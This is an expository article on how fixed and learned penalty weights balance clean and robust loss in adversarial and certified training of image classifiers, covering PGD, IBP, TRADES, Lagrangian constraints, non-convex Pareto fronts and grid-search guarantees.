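# Fixed and learned penalty weights in adversarial and certified training of deep networks

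## Robust training and the weights it uses

Robust training trains a neural network to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change to the pixels that a person would not notice. A change chosen to cause such an error is called an adversarial perturbation. Training against these perturbations tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so researchers usually minimise a sum of two losses, one measured on altered inputs and one on the originals, with a coefficient that sets their relative weight. They have mostly picked the coefficient by hand or by trying a list of values, but some newer methods adjust it during training.

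### Threat model and robust loss

Robustness here always means robustness to one stated family of changes that an adversary may make, called the threat model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of valid inputs within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation radius. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, may change by up to 8, and all of them may change at once. A slight rotation of the same photograph will usually fall outside this set, although a person would still recognise the object.

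Write f(x) for the class probabilities that a network with parameters θ gives for an input x, y for the correct label, and ℓ for the loss on one example. The usual choice of ℓ is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The clean loss is its average over unperturbed data:

C(θ) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The robust loss is the average of the worst value that an allowed perturbation δ can produce:

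R(θ) = E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made minimising R central to the subject. This requires solving a maximisation over perturbations inside a minimisation over parameters. R can never be smaller than C, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged.

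The inner maximisation is hard to solve. Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the search is easy, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in reasonable time. Its solver did prove properties of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 ReLUs each, because it could avoid fixing many of the units as on or off. The largest CIFAR-10 classifier in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) has about 230,000 hidden units, and training requires solving the maximisation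 again for every image at every step. Gradient methods can also miss the maximum, because the loss is not a concave function of δ and can have many peaks of different heights, and these methods stop at whichever peak they reach.

### Estimates from below and from above

Training methods therefore put an estimate in place of the maximum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere inside the allowed set and repeats one step:

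δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(∇ℓ(f(x + δ), y)) ]

The gradient with respect to δ gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The sign keeps only "up" or "down", η is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. The "descent" in the method's name refers to the negative of the loss, since the method increases the loss itself. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of length ε from the original image. In Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, PGD makes a perturbed copy of each training image, and the network learns from the copy as it would from an ordinary image.

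An adversary could use any perturbation that PGD finds, so the loss PGD reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the size of the gap has to be studied empirically. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues found such a point for a small network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search within the same radius found a perturbed image that the network classified as a two.

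PGD can also fail because of its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as Croce and Hein show. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but can make the attack fail. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far; one of these replaces cross-entropy with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in every case but one, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Accuracies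 measured with PGD alone are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) errs in the opposite direction. It replaces each input value with the interval that the threat model allows and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. The scheme of Gowal and colleagues computes each interval from its midpoint and half-width. For a unit that computes max(0, 2a − 3b), with inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 and a radius of 0.1, the midpoint of the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. The half-width is the radius times the sum of the absolute coefficients, 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the sum lies in [−0.1, 0.9]. Because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends gives the unit's output interval, [0, 0.9]. At the last layer, every class has an interval for its score. Combining the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of every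 other class gives a loss that no allowed perturbation can exceed. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bound is valid, but it may be loose. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds x to −x. The true output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as independent. Gowal and colleagues found that this looseness matters less than expected if the network is trained on the bound itself, because the parameters then adapt until the bound is fairly tight. In this way they raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images provably classified correctly at radius 8/255 from about 22% to 32%.

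Empirical robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under a specific attack. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack could only lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true figure lies between these two, which differ by 64 images in a test set of 10,000.

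### What robustness costs on clean data

Robust training needs a weight because making a network more robust lowers its accuracy on clean data. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. Standard training gave 94.0% clean accuracy and 0.01% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, while training on PGD examples gave 83.8% and 48.1%.

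Later models have higher clean and robust accuracy, but most still trail ordinary networks in clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Across all the data sets, only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their matched counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

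*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches between negative and positive every ε. A classifier that matches these labels exactly makes no errors on clean data, but the adversary can move any input to a point with the other label and cause an error. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and the adversary cannot make it any worse. Real images are hardly arranged this way, and the example proves only that data can force a trade-off. For real images, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reviews another explanation, that networks rely on features which predict the label well but which a small perturbation can disrupt.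 It also notes that additional unlabelled training data improves the available trade-offs. If so, part of the lost accuracy comes from a shortage of data, and the numbers above reflect current methods more than the task.

### The weighted sum and TRADES

The plainest way to put both concerns into one objective is to add them:

minimise R(θ) + w · C(θ)

The penalty weight w sets how much robust loss may rise in return for a given fall in clean loss. At w = 2, a fall of 0.1 in clean loss offsets a rise of up to 0.2 in robust loss. Setting w = 0 gives pure robust training, and a very large w amounts to ordinary training.

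TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, splits the objective differently. They observe that robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to push them across. TRADES keeps the clean loss for the ordinary error and adds a second term to discourage the boundary error. In the notation now common, which *SORA* (2026) uses (with 1/λ for β), the loss is:

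C(θ) + β · E[ max D(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ], with the maximum again over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of predicted probabilities differs from another. The added term compares the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images and does not use the correct label. The term is zero for a network that makes the same prediction for every input, and in the striped example the TRADES solution approaches the always-positive classifier as β grows.

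Raising w favours clean accuracy, while raising β favours robustness. Dividing the weighted sum by w gives C + (1/w) · R, so β resembles 1/w. But β multiplies a divergence between two predictions rather than a robust loss, so the usual CIFAR-10 setting of β = 6 is not equivalent to w = 1/6.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. Five of them show the pattern:

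| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 adds little more than one. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to the weight. That is fair for MNIST, where clean accuracy moved by only a quarter of a point over the whole range. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by five points between β = 1 and β = 5, which is enough to make the choice of weight matter.

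No network in the CIFAR-10 series scores higher than another on both measures, so the series approximates a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which one objective cannot improve without the other getting worse. In the comparison by Robey and colleagues, a network trained on FGSM examples reached 72.6% clean accuracy and 40.7% accuracy under PGD. The PGD-trained network did better on both, so the FGSM-trained network is not on the front.

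To choose a single network, researchers commonly use grid search, training one model for each weight in a finite list and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. When each model has two scores, they must also decide what counts as best. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that some researchers in certified training tuned for certified accuracy alone, others tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most did not say what they had tuned for.

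### A limit in place of a weight

An exchange rate between two losses is an odd thing to have to specify. Someone who deploys a classifier is more likely to know how much ordinary performance it must keep. Robey and colleagues therefore state the problem with a limit:

minimise R(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ ρ

The constraint level ρ is the highest acceptable clean loss. It refers to the loss and not to accuracy, so a requirement such as "at least 85% correct" still needs some translation. To solve a problem of this kind one usually forms its Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

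L(θ, ν) = R(θ) + ν · [ C(θ) − ρ ], with ν ≥ 0

For any fixed multiplier ν, the term −νρ is constant, so minimising the Lagrangian over θ is the same as minimising the weighted sum with w = ν. But a person sets w before training and keeps it fixed, while ν changes during training. It grows when the clean loss exceeds ρ and shrinks, though never below zero, when the clean loss is below ρ.

### Three roles of a weight

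Papers also weight other quantities, often using the same names ("trade-off parameter", "regularisation parameter"), and a result about one kind of weight may not hold for another. Three kinds of weight matter here.

- Balancing clean against robust loss, as w, β and ν all do: R(θ) + w · C(θ).
- Putting a price γ on perturbations, so that the adversary has no fixed radius but pays for the distance c between the original x and the altered input x′: E[ max over x′ of ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ · c(x, x′) ]. A higher price keeps the perturbations smaller.
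- Mixing a certified bound V(θ), such as the one from IBP, with an attack-based loss A(θ), as in the MTL-IBP loss that Kaulen and colleagues describe: α · V(θ) + (1 − α) · A(θ). Both terms estimate the same robust loss, V from above and A from below.

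## Why a fixed weight may miss the constrained optimum

Suppose someone wants the network with the lowest robust loss R(θ) among those whose clean loss C(θ) is at most ρ. If both losses are convex in the parameters, then under mild conditions there is a weight w for which minimising R(θ) + w · C(θ) gives that network. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so there may be no such weight. A fixed weight still provides a weaker guarantee, which does not require convexity.

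### What every weight guarantees

In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, Everett (1963) used multipliers to divide limited resources among independent activities. The method applies to any real-valued functions on any set, so it covers the losses of a deep network. Let R(θ) be the robust loss and C(θ) the clean loss. By Everett's main theorem, if θ₁ minimises R(θ) + w · C(θ) over all networks for some w ≥ 0, then no network with a clean loss at least as low as that of θ₁ has a lower robust loss.

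The proof is short. Let θ₂ be any network with C(θ₂) ≤ C(θ₁). Then

R(θ₁) + w · C(θ₁) ≤ R(θ₂) + w · C(θ₂) ≤ R(θ₂) + w · C(θ₁)

The left inequality holds because θ₁ minimises the sum, and the right one holds because the clean loss of θ₂ is no higher than that of θ₁. Subtracting w · C(θ₁) from both ends leaves R(θ₁) ≤ R(θ₂).

The minimiser for any fixed weight therefore also solves a constrained problem, but the limit in that problem is the minimiser's own clean loss. If w = 2 gives a network with clean loss 0.37, no network with clean loss at or below 0.37 is more robust. If a clean loss of 0.5 would have been acceptable, this result shows only that the most robust network with clean loss at most 0.5 is at least as robust as this one.

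Solving the problem for a chosen ρ requires a weight whose minimiser has a clean loss of exactly ρ. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, relaxed this condition slightly by also allowing a clean loss below ρ when w = 0, since the limit then has no effect on the answer. They showed that finding such a weight and minimiser amounts to finding a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where θ minimises L for the given ν and ν maximises L for the given θ. They also warned that no such multiplier exists for many problems of practical interest.

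Everett had called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true one. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), a letter to the same journal, objected to the word. It considers simple problems in which only the objective is non-convex. Minimising for each multiplier is easy in these problems, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation of the wanted solution. The two claims are compatible because each minimiser solves the constrained problem whose limit is its own clean loss, but there may be no minimiser with the clean loss one wants.

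The theorem assumes an exact global minimum, which gradient training of a deep network can hardly guarantee. If the weighted sum at θ₁ is only within τ of its minimum, the robust loss of θ₁ is still within τ of the best for its clean loss, but nobody can measure τ for a large network. The theorem also covers only the quantities that training minimises. When PGD replaces the inner maximum, the theorem applies to the loss under PGD on the training images. For TRADES, it guarantees that no network with an equally small divergence term has a lower clean loss.

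### When the right weight exists

In the convex case, the right weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) justify this in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties. Suppose that C and R are convex and differentiable, and that the best network within the limit has a multiplier ν. At that network the gradient of R + ν · C is zero. Because ν is non-negative, R + ν · C is also convex, so any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. The constrained optimum therefore also minimises the weighted sum with w = ν.

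A multiplier exists if some network has a clean loss strictly below ρ. This is Slater's condition, which the MIT lecture course *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) states for general convex problems.

Suppose a model has one parameter x, a robust loss of (1 − x)² and a clean loss of x², and the clean loss must be at most 0.25. The best choice is x = 0.5, where the robust loss is also 0.25. The weighted sum (1 − x)² + w · x² has its minimum at x = 1/(1 + w), so w = 1 gives the same solution. Every limit between 0 and 1 has a corresponding weight, such as w = 1.5 for a limit of 0.16 and w = 4 for 0.04. The weight is also the rate at which the best robust loss falls as the limit loosens. Moving the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers the best robust loss by about 0.01, which matches w = 1.

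Adversarially trained linear regression is a real example of this. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the squared error is convex in the coefficients for any data distribution, and that the maximum over the distributions an adversary can produce is therefore convex too. Varying the weight then finds almost all Pareto-optimal points. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives its whole trade-off curve between clean and adversarial error by varying the weight.

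Even the right weight can miss the constrained optimum if part of the trade-off curve is a straight line. Every point on the line has the same weighted sum at that weight, so a minimiser may land anywhere along it. This cannot happen if the objective is strictly convex.

The losses need not be convex in the parameters for a fixed weight to reach the constrained optimum. Whether it can depends on the shape of the set of loss pairs that networks can attain. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) describe a condition they call hidden convexity, in which a one-to-one change of variables turns every objective into a strongly convex function, although each is non-convex in the original parameters. Every weight then has a single solution, and every Pareto-optimal point is the solution for some weight. They list settings where the condition provably holds, including some forms of nonlinear least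 squares, inventory control and reinforcement learning with a regularised policy, but the list does not include robust image classification.

### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues prove that without convexity the right weight may not exist. Their example again has one parameter x, between 0 and π/2:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε

On this interval, cos x falls and sin x rises as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x within the limit, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this gives x = π/6 ≈ 0.524 and cos x ≈ 0.866.

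Replacing the limit with a weight w gives the problem of minimising cos x + w · sin x. The second derivative is −cos x − w · sin x, which is negative inside the interval for every w ≥ 0. The sum is therefore concave, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. For w below 1, the minimiser is π/2, where sin x = 1, twice the limit. For w above 1, the minimiser is 0, where sin x = 0 and the objective cos x is 1 instead of 0.866. At w = 1, both endpoints are minimisers.

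| w | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = π/6 (the constrained optimum) | Sum at x = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.200 |
| 0.577 | 1.000 | 1.155 | 0.577 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.366 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.866 | 2.000 |

In the row for w = 0.577, the weight is the one the convex theory recommends, which is the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, ε/√(1 − ε²). With this weight, the gradient of the weighted sum is zero at the constrained optimum, π/6, but that point maximizes the sum over the whole interval instead of minimizing it.

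Gradient descent makes the failure harder to recognise because it finds a local minimum, which is not necessarily the global one. With w = 0.577, a run that starts at x = 0.5 ends at 0, while a run that starts at 0.6 ends at π/2. Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova (2021), *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* The post explains that changing the weight changes how many starting points end at each extreme, but no setting produces a compromise. A practitioner who plots only the total loss may conclude that the weight is "really sensitive" and needs more tuning. The post also compares two models with the same losses and the same optimiser. Tuning the weight can reach any trade-off in one model but none in the other, so convexity of the loss in the model's outputs does not determine whether tuning will work.

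### Three networks and a gap

The same failure occurs when there are only a few candidates. Imagine that training can produce three networks:

| Network | Clean loss | Robust loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 + 0.2w |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 + 0.5w |
| C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 0.8w |

None of the three networks is worse than another on both losses, so all of them are on the Pareto front. If the clean loss may be at most 0.5, C does not qualify and B is the best choice, with a robust loss of 1.6 against 2.0 for A. But B does not have the lowest weighted sum at any w, because its sum is lower than A's only if w is below 1.33 and lower than C's only if w is above 2. A has the lowest sum when w is above 1.67, and C does when w is below 1.67. At w = 1.67, A and C tie at 2.33, and B's sum is 2.43.

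On a plot of robust loss against clean loss, networks with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line whose slope is set by w. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it touches only the last attainable point. B lies above the segment joining A and C, so for any w, either A or C has a smaller weighted sum than B. The same holds wherever a Pareto front bulges away from the origin. De Weck and Willcox, in lecture slides on engineering design, add that trying more closely spaced weights does not help. A finer grid can only locate the switch from A to C more precisely. For problems with yes-or-no decisions, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution to an Integer Programming Problem* (1968) gives a matching result that multipliers can produce an optimal solution if and only if it is an extreme point (a corner) of the associated convex set.

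The Lagrangian can be used to measure the discrepancy. For a given ν, the lowest value of R + ν · (C − 0.5) is the smallest of 2.0 − 0.3ν for network A, 1.6 for B and 1.0 + 0.3ν for C. As ν grows from zero, this minimum rises with network C's value until ν = 1.67, then falls with A's. Its peak, the dual value, is 1.5. The constrained optimum is 1.6, so the duality gap is 0.1. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the dual value is 0.5 and the true optimum is 0.866, so the gap is much larger, at 0.366. There are theoretical reasons to expect small gaps for rich classes of models. But the gap understates how much worse the result may be with a fixed weight. A person who can only choose w must settle for A to stay within the limit, and A's robust loss is 0.4 higher than the constrained optimum.

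Choosing at random between A and C closes the gap. If a coin toss decides which network answers each input, the expected clean loss is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 and the expected robust loss is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5, which is better than B. Brooks and Geoffrion find the probability of using each candidate by solving a linear programme, and with one constraint the solution needs at most two candidates. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same remedy for networks that learn several tasks, since mixing makes the set of attainable losses convex. If an adversary has to choose a perturbation before the coin lands, the robust loss is at most 1.5, because the same perturbation must work against both networks. However, the mixture meets the limit on clean loss only on average, and half of all inputs go to C, whose clean loss is 0.8. Whether that is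 acceptable depends on the reason for the limit.

A multiplier that changes during training may also fail to find B. Suppose ν starts at 0, and each step chooses the network with the lowest Lagrangian exactly, then adds the violation, which is the clean loss minus 0.5, to ν. Network C is chosen first and violates the limit by 0.3, so ν rises in steps of 0.3 until it reaches 1.8. The minimiser is then A, which is 0.3 under the limit, so ν drops back to 1.5. C becomes the minimiser again, and the choice keeps alternating between C and A. Smaller steps keep ν closer to 1.67 but never produce B. Averaging over the alternation gives the coin toss between A and C. Ramirez and colleagues did reach the constrained optimum at every limit they tested in the cosine problem, where the parameter moves by small gradient steps, but only after damping the multiplier's updates.

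Adding the losses causes the problem, not weighting them. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) uses Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest of the weighted losses and so can reach points where the front is not convex. For the three networks, minimising the larger of a · C and R selects network B for any a between 2 and 4. At a = 3, the larger value is 2.0 for network A, 1.6 for network B and 2.4 for network C. Someone still has to find a, and a limit of 0.5 does not indicate that a should be between 2 and 4.

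### The case for stating a limit

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that fixed weights are usually the wrong default when a problem has requirements that must be met. Their argument has three premises, each open to a different objection.

The cosine example proves that in a non-convex problem, the constrained optimum can be out of reach for every weight. It does not show how often this happens in deep learning or how much worse the results are when it does. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that checking for it would require knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which would mean having already solved the constrained problem.

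Their next premise, that nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, applies even to convex problems. The right weight depends on the units of the losses. If the robust loss is measured in units half as large, the right weight doubles, while a limit on clean loss stays the same. In the example with (1 − x)² and x², nobody could tell from the limit of 0.04 alone that the right weight is 4. Ramirez and colleagues therefore distinguish a badly chosen weight, which changes the problem being solved, from a badly chosen step size for the multiplier, which means solving the right problem poorly. The distinction is sound, though a multiplier that fails to settle can also leave a network that breaks the limit.

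A tuned weight is often adequate. Ramirez and colleagues grant that fixed penalties often make a serviceable baseline, since they keep the standard training code and add no new variables. If the trade-off curve is smooth and someone who asked for a clean loss of 0.50 gets 0.48, the loss of robustness is probably too small to justify a more complex method. Ramirez and colleagues answer that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. That is true, but 0.48 does meet a requirement of at most 0.50. Their objection matters when tuning jumps from one side of the limit to far on the other, as with A and C.

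Finally, the argument assumes that there is a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues describe a classifier that must show no fairness gap between groups. Under a fixed weight, its developers can lower the coefficient, gain accuracy and report only the accuracy. This weakens the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning. A stated limit makes such a change visible, because anyone can check the network against it. This argument is more about accountability than optimisation, and developers can address much of it while still using weights if they publish the limit, train with several weights and discard every network that violates it. The network they choose may be worse than the constrained optimum, but the requirement stays public.

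Many goals are not requirements. A penalty suits a regulariser, a soft preference or a proxy with no clear threshold, and Ramirez and colleagues agree that a hard limit would impose too sharp a cutoff in such cases. Most research on robust training is similar, since it seeks a good compromise on a benchmark and sets no minimum for clean performance. If a researcher would trade the two losses at a constant rate, the weighted sum is the correct objective, and B should lose. At a rate of 1.5, for example, B's total is 2.35, against 2.30 for A and 2.20 for C. The networks that no fixed weight can reach matter to someone whose rate varies, who would give up a lot to avoid a very bad score on either loss but less to improve a decent one. Such a person may well prefer B without having any limit in mind.

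Constraints also have practical drawbacks. Training estimates them from small, noisy batches of data, the updates may oscillate, and a limit that holds on the training images may fail on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues respond that penalties suffer from the same noise and need not generalise any better. That seems right, so both methods still require checking clean performance on held-out data.

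### The shape of real trade-off curves

How much the non-convexity premise matters in practice depends largely on whether the trade-off curves of real networks are non-convex near the limits that people care about. Degrave and Korshunova assert that most applications have fronts with both convex and concave parts, but they offer only drawings of hypothetical fronts. *PINNverse* (2025), which fits differential equations with neural networks, repeats the claim and cites earlier work for it. There is little evidence about clean and robust loss in image classifiers, and most of it is indirect.

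Published trade-off curves can hide concave stretches of the true front. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) approximates such a curve by training networks with different weights on the clean and adversarial losses and joining the resulting points. If training found exact minimisers, the points would all lie on a convex curve, whatever the shape of the true front. A concave stretch would appear as a straight line between two widely separated points, and readers would mistake that line for part of the front.

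A concave stretch would also show up as a jump, with two nearly equal weights producing very different networks. The TRADES results of Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show no large jump: clean accuracy fell gradually as β rose, whereas the cosine example would have put every network at one of two extremes. But the tested values of β are far apart, and a concave stretch one or two points of clean accuracy wide could easily lie between them. That is enough to matter to someone with a firm limit.

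The most developed theory comes from Hu and colleagues, who study linear networks that share a hidden layer between several regression tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best loss at once, so the front is a single point and any choice of weights reaches it. With fewer units, improving one task can worsen another. Hu and colleagues analyse two such cases, a layer with a single unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. With a single unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions about the front, this condition is also necessary. In a simple random model, the probability that it holds falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

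They tested the prediction on three tasks involving robot-arm torques. They trained 100,000 linear networks, each with random task weights. Nearly all the solutions favoured one or two tasks, leaving a large balanced region in the middle of the Pareto front empty. Two methods designed for multiple objectives did find networks in that region.

This failure occurs on real data, but it does not transfer to robust training. The negative result of Hu and colleagues needs at least three tasks, and robust training usually balances two losses. With two tasks, flipping one sign always removes a negative correlation, so by their theorem weighted sums then reach the entire front. Robust loss also contains a maximum over perturbations, unlike the loss in an ordinary regression task. Hu and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to networks with ReLUs.

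Experiments with deep networks have mostly failed to find networks that no fixed weighting can reach. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared fixed weights with five methods that alter the weights or gradients during training, using models that translate from English into two languages. For French and Chinese, all five methods produced networks on the front that fixed weights had already traced, and the results for French and German were similar. For French and Romanian, a fixed weighting did better than all five on test data for both languages. These results do not show that the fronts have no concave parts, because the task weights hardly moved in most of the runs the paper plotted. The methods therefore behaved much like fixed weights and would have missed the same networks. None of them aimed at a stated limit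 on one loss, which is the most direct way to reach a concave part of the front.

*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which trains one network to edit others, offers a closer comparison. To reduce bias in predictions from census records, it tested weighted sums against a search method that doesn't assume convexity and can target a chosen balance between the objectives. The two Pareto fronts looked similar, although the search method needed fewer settings to cover its front. This is evidence against a large concave region, but only for one small tabular problem with a different pair of objectives.

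A direct test for robust classifiers would train one group of networks under closely spaced limits on clean loss and another with a fine grid of penalty weights, then check whether any networks in the first group reach trade-offs that fall in the gaps between those of the second. Until someone finds such networks at a useful perturbation radius, an optimum that no fixed weight can reach remains proven possible for deep classifiers but unobserved. Even on a perfectly convex front, the multiplier is unknown in advance, and someone has to find the weight that matches the limit.

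## What a grid search guarantees

The usual way to look for that weight is a grid search, which picks a winner among K networks by their scores on n held-out images. If the aim is the highest true robust accuracy, the winner can fall short of the best possible network for four separate reasons, and the shortfalls add up. With invented figures:

| Network | True robust accuracy (%) | Reason for the drop from the row above |
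|---|---|---|
| Best at any weight, with perfect training | 54 | |
| Best at a weight on the grid, with perfect training | 53 | The best weight lies between two grid points |
| Best of the K networks actually trained | 51 | Training found worse networks than the weights allow |
| Highest score on unlimited held-out data | 48 | The score measures something other than robust accuracy |
| Highest score on n held-out images | 47 | The n images are only a sample |

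Here the winner is 7 points below the top row, and a larger held-out set could recover only the last of those 7 points. An optimum that no fixed weight can reach would be above the top row.

### Missed weights and lucky runs

Measuring accuracy at ten weights does not limit what it could be at an eleventh, unless accuracy changes slowly with the weight. If accuracy changed by at most 2 points per doubling of the weight, a grid that doubles at every step would come within 1 point of the best accuracy in its range, because every weight in that range is within half a doubling of a grid point. But nobody knows the rate of change before training, and it can be high. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, studied several ways of mixing an attack-based loss with an IBP bound. When they mixed the logarithms of the two losses,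 the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 were all close to α = 0.1.

A finer grid doesn't help if the problem is a setting that the grid holds fixed. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP networks at 20 values of α from 10⁻⁶ to 1, copying every other setting from the best published configuration. They compared the results with those of a search that also varied the other settings, such as the perturbation radius used in training and the number of initial epochs on clean images. The wider search roughly matched the grid at radius 8/255 and found better trade-offs at 2/255.

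Luck also affects the results for networks in the grid. De Palma and colleagues trained one configuration four times at radius 8/255, and its certified accuracy ranged from 34.7% to 35.3%. That range is wider than the differences between the three loss functions they were comparing, which scored from 35.0% to 35.4%. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations on their Pareto fronts with three random seeds each. On the averaged scores, some configurations did worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy, so a lucky run had put them on the front. A researcher who only wants one good network can keep a lucky one, but its score can mislead anyone who concludes that the penalty weight itself is good and uses it again.

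### The selection bound

For sampling noise there is a real guarantee, and it needs no assumptions about the networks. Let a be the accuracy of one trained network over the whole population of images, and â its accuracy on n held-out images drawn independently from that population. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P( |â − a| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

This covers one network. The chance that at least one of K scores is off by t or more is at most the sum of the K separate chances, which is called the union bound. Setting that sum, 2K · exp(−2nt²), equal to a small failure probability δ gives

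t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) uses the same step to make one error bound hold for k classifiers at once, by allowing the bound to fail with probability δ/k for each one. The classifiers need not be independent.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network's score is within t of its true accuracy. The winner's true accuracy is then at least its score minus t. Its score is at least that of the network with the highest true accuracy on the grid, which is at least that network's true accuracy minus t. The winner's true accuracy is therefore within 2t of the highest on the grid.

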